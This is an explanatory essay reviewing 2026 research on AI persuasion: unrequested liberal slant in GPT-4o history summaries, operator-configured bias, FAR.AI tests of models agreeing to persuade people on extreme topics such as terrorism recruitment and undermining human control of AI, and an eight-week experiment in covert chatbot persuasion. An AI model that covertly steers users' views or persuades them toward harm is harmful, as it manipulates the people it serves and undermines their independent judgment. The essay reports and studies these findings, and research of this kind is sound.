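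Giving facts can be as persuasive as trying to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI with no instruction to persuade, but free to give relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief in conspiracies by 11.6 points, about as much as a version told to persuade. The interval around the difference runs from −3.7 to 4.9 points, so the instruction might still matter somewhat. Another version, which had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, reduced belief by only 3.8 points. An honest tutor will therefore tend to be persuasive whether or not it is told to persuade.

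### Influence that nobody asked for

A system might change people's views without trying to, because of how it presents information. Taken literally, the use premise covers only systems that try to persuade.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, using summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests for courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities. They randomly assigned 1,912 participants to read summaries from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. The prompt for the default GPT-4o summaries asked for the perspective of a "historian and teacher" and did not tell the model to persuade. For two other versions, the researchers gave the model liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the versions were factually accurate.

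Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column shows the difference converted to the 0 to 100 scale used in the other experiments.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +2.5 |
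| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −2.8 |

The default summaries made opinions more liberal than Wikipedia's did, with about half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries. The effect was small and barely statistically significant. When Shu and colleagues split participants by their own politics, they found no significant difference between default and Wikipedia summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no difference in each group. The experiment shows that two accurate accounts of the same events can leave people with slightly different opinions, but because it had no group that read nothing, it doesn't show which account moved them.

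The slant does not seem limited to these two events or to the teacher prompt. The researchers found that GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way, and that it did so with a simpler prompt. But slanted text does not necessarily change a reader's opinion, and they measured opinions on only two events.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* similarly found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The paper attributes this to the positive framing that the models added without being asked.

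In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a model shifted people's opinions relative to a control group even without explicit instructions to persuade. The model's arguments for one side moved people about two and a half times as far as its arguments for the other. The study is weaker evidence about ordinary use because the model's stance seems to have been part of the experimental design.

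Operators can also deliberately build in a slant. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking using an AI system that researchers had configured to favour one side. Participants' views moved towards that side, more than they did when people read similar suggestions as static text. Warning participants about the bias did not prevent the shift.

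These systems could influence people without any incentive, so removing the incentive would not have helped. Making the summaries more balanced would help, but someone would have to decide what a balanced account of a strike looks like.

### Persuasion on request

A model also uses its skill when a person asks it to persuade someone else. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested how often models comply when the topic is dangerous. Their test, described in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, instructs a model to persuade a user of a statement. Topics range from the claim that cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. The test records only whether the model tries, because trying to persuade real people on the dangerous topics would be unethical.

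In the first round, in August 2025, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion on about a quarter of the clearly harmful topics. Models often agreed to persuade other people to commit crimes that they almost always refused to help a user commit. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on those topics. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which earlier models had almost never refused.

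Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, complied with nearly all the requests on clearly harmful topics, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate fell to 75% when Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the exercise as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When the model was set to reason for longer before answering, the rate was about 25%.

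These results show that a developer can change how often a model attempts persuasion, and that this rate does not follow general capability. All three models were capable, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Persuasive skill did not necessarily change with the rate of attempts. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models, but found no clear evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues note that the estimated odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled. They think the model probably did become more effective, though the margins of error in Google's test were too wide to tell.

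Training a model to refuse is therefore more useful to a developer worried about misuse than withholding a persuasion reward. Refusals need repeated testing, however, because they rose and fell across Google's successive Gemini Pro releases, with no steady improvement.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest test of what covert persuasion might achieve in ordinary use is by Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla, who had also worked on the comparison of frontier models, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three versions:

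- *Covert*: whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of it without revealing that it was doing so.
- *Ordinary*: the chatbot had no such instruction.
- *Open*: people used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, the effects would be about 1 and 11 points, which would make the open conversation about as persuasive as those in the earlier survey experiments.

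The covert effect may be zero. With three groups of equal size and no adjustment for earlier opinions, the margin of error would be about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting would narrow it, but even the unadjusted margin rules out an effect close to that of the open conversation.

Kalla instructed the chatbot to persuade people, so the experiment tests what happens when a chatbot tries to, not whether one would try unasked. The result is somewhat reassuring for a developer who fears that a model might secretly push a political view, at least for a single policy and a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up.

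The small average has more than one possible explanation. If the policy came up in conversations with only one participant in ten, and the chatbot moved those people as far as the open conversation did, the average would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average would be similar if the chatbot argued with everyone but covert arguments were a tenth as effective. The timing also favours the open conversation, because it came after the weeks of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument from the first week.

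Comparing participants by how often they raised the policy would help separate these explanations, though people who often talk about economic policy probably have firmer views on it. A cleaner experiment would randomly vary how often the chatbot brings up the policy.

### Why effects outside experiments are hard to find

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli asks why AI models that beat expert human persuaders in studies have had so little visible effect elsewhere. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so he would expect to see evidence of their persuading people. He finds none, and concludes that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. He thinks this matters beyond politics, because it suggests that progress on tasks with measurable results may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to judge.

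The main reply is that the models can persuade but lack an audience. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change "under enforced exposure", leaving aside what people think of such outreach. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for example, participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and those assigned to a chatbot had up to 500 seconds with it. A campaign cannot assign voters to a conversation, and most people would never have opened the page outside a survey.

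As a rough calculation, suppose that a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot, that the conversation moves each of them by 10 points, and that 40% of the effect remains a month later, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The average shift across all voters is then 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, too small for any opinion poll to detect, even though the chatbot was as persuasive as in the experiments.

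Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The conversation is very cheap, but the campaign still has to pay for attention, so it saves only roughly a quarter to a half. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* also reports, from Chen and colleagues' research, that the difficulty of getting people to engage with political chatbots greatly limits the chatbots' effect.

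Kalla's experiment supports the reply more strongly than these estimates do, because it compared covert and open persuasion on the same policy in one study. Open conversations moved people about as much as in other experiments, so an inability to persuade does not explain why covert persuasion had no effect. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

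Another possible explanation is that people change their survey answers but not their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this by measuring political behaviour as well as attitudes, and found sizeable effects on behaviour too. The donations in the 2026 comparison with professional canvassers also suggest that behaviour changes. But in these experiments too, people had agreed to talk to an AI.

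The reply is weak unless it predicts where effects should appear, because anyone can blame a missing effect on exposure. Effects should be largest where people already pay attention to what a model says about a subject. The writing study described by UNN fits this, since its participants were working on the issue the AI system was slanted on. Effects should also grow if campaigns find ways to start conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the midterm elections, mostly to hear from voters but sometimes to persuade them.

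People also disagree about what counts as persuasive skill. The experiments measure how far a model moves someone who is already listening. In politics, getting people to listen is a large part of persuading them, and nobody has shown that language models are good at it. Someone who counts this as part of persuasive skill can reasonably agree with Tadepalli that models do not yet have that skill.

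The shortage of attention affects a campaign much more than the developer of a popular assistant, whose users have already started the conversation. The relevant condition for a developer is the covert one in Kalla's experiment, which had a small effect, estimated at one percentage point. If that estimate is right, a chatbot with 100 million users that covertly opposed each user's view of a policy would still change about a million people's answers.
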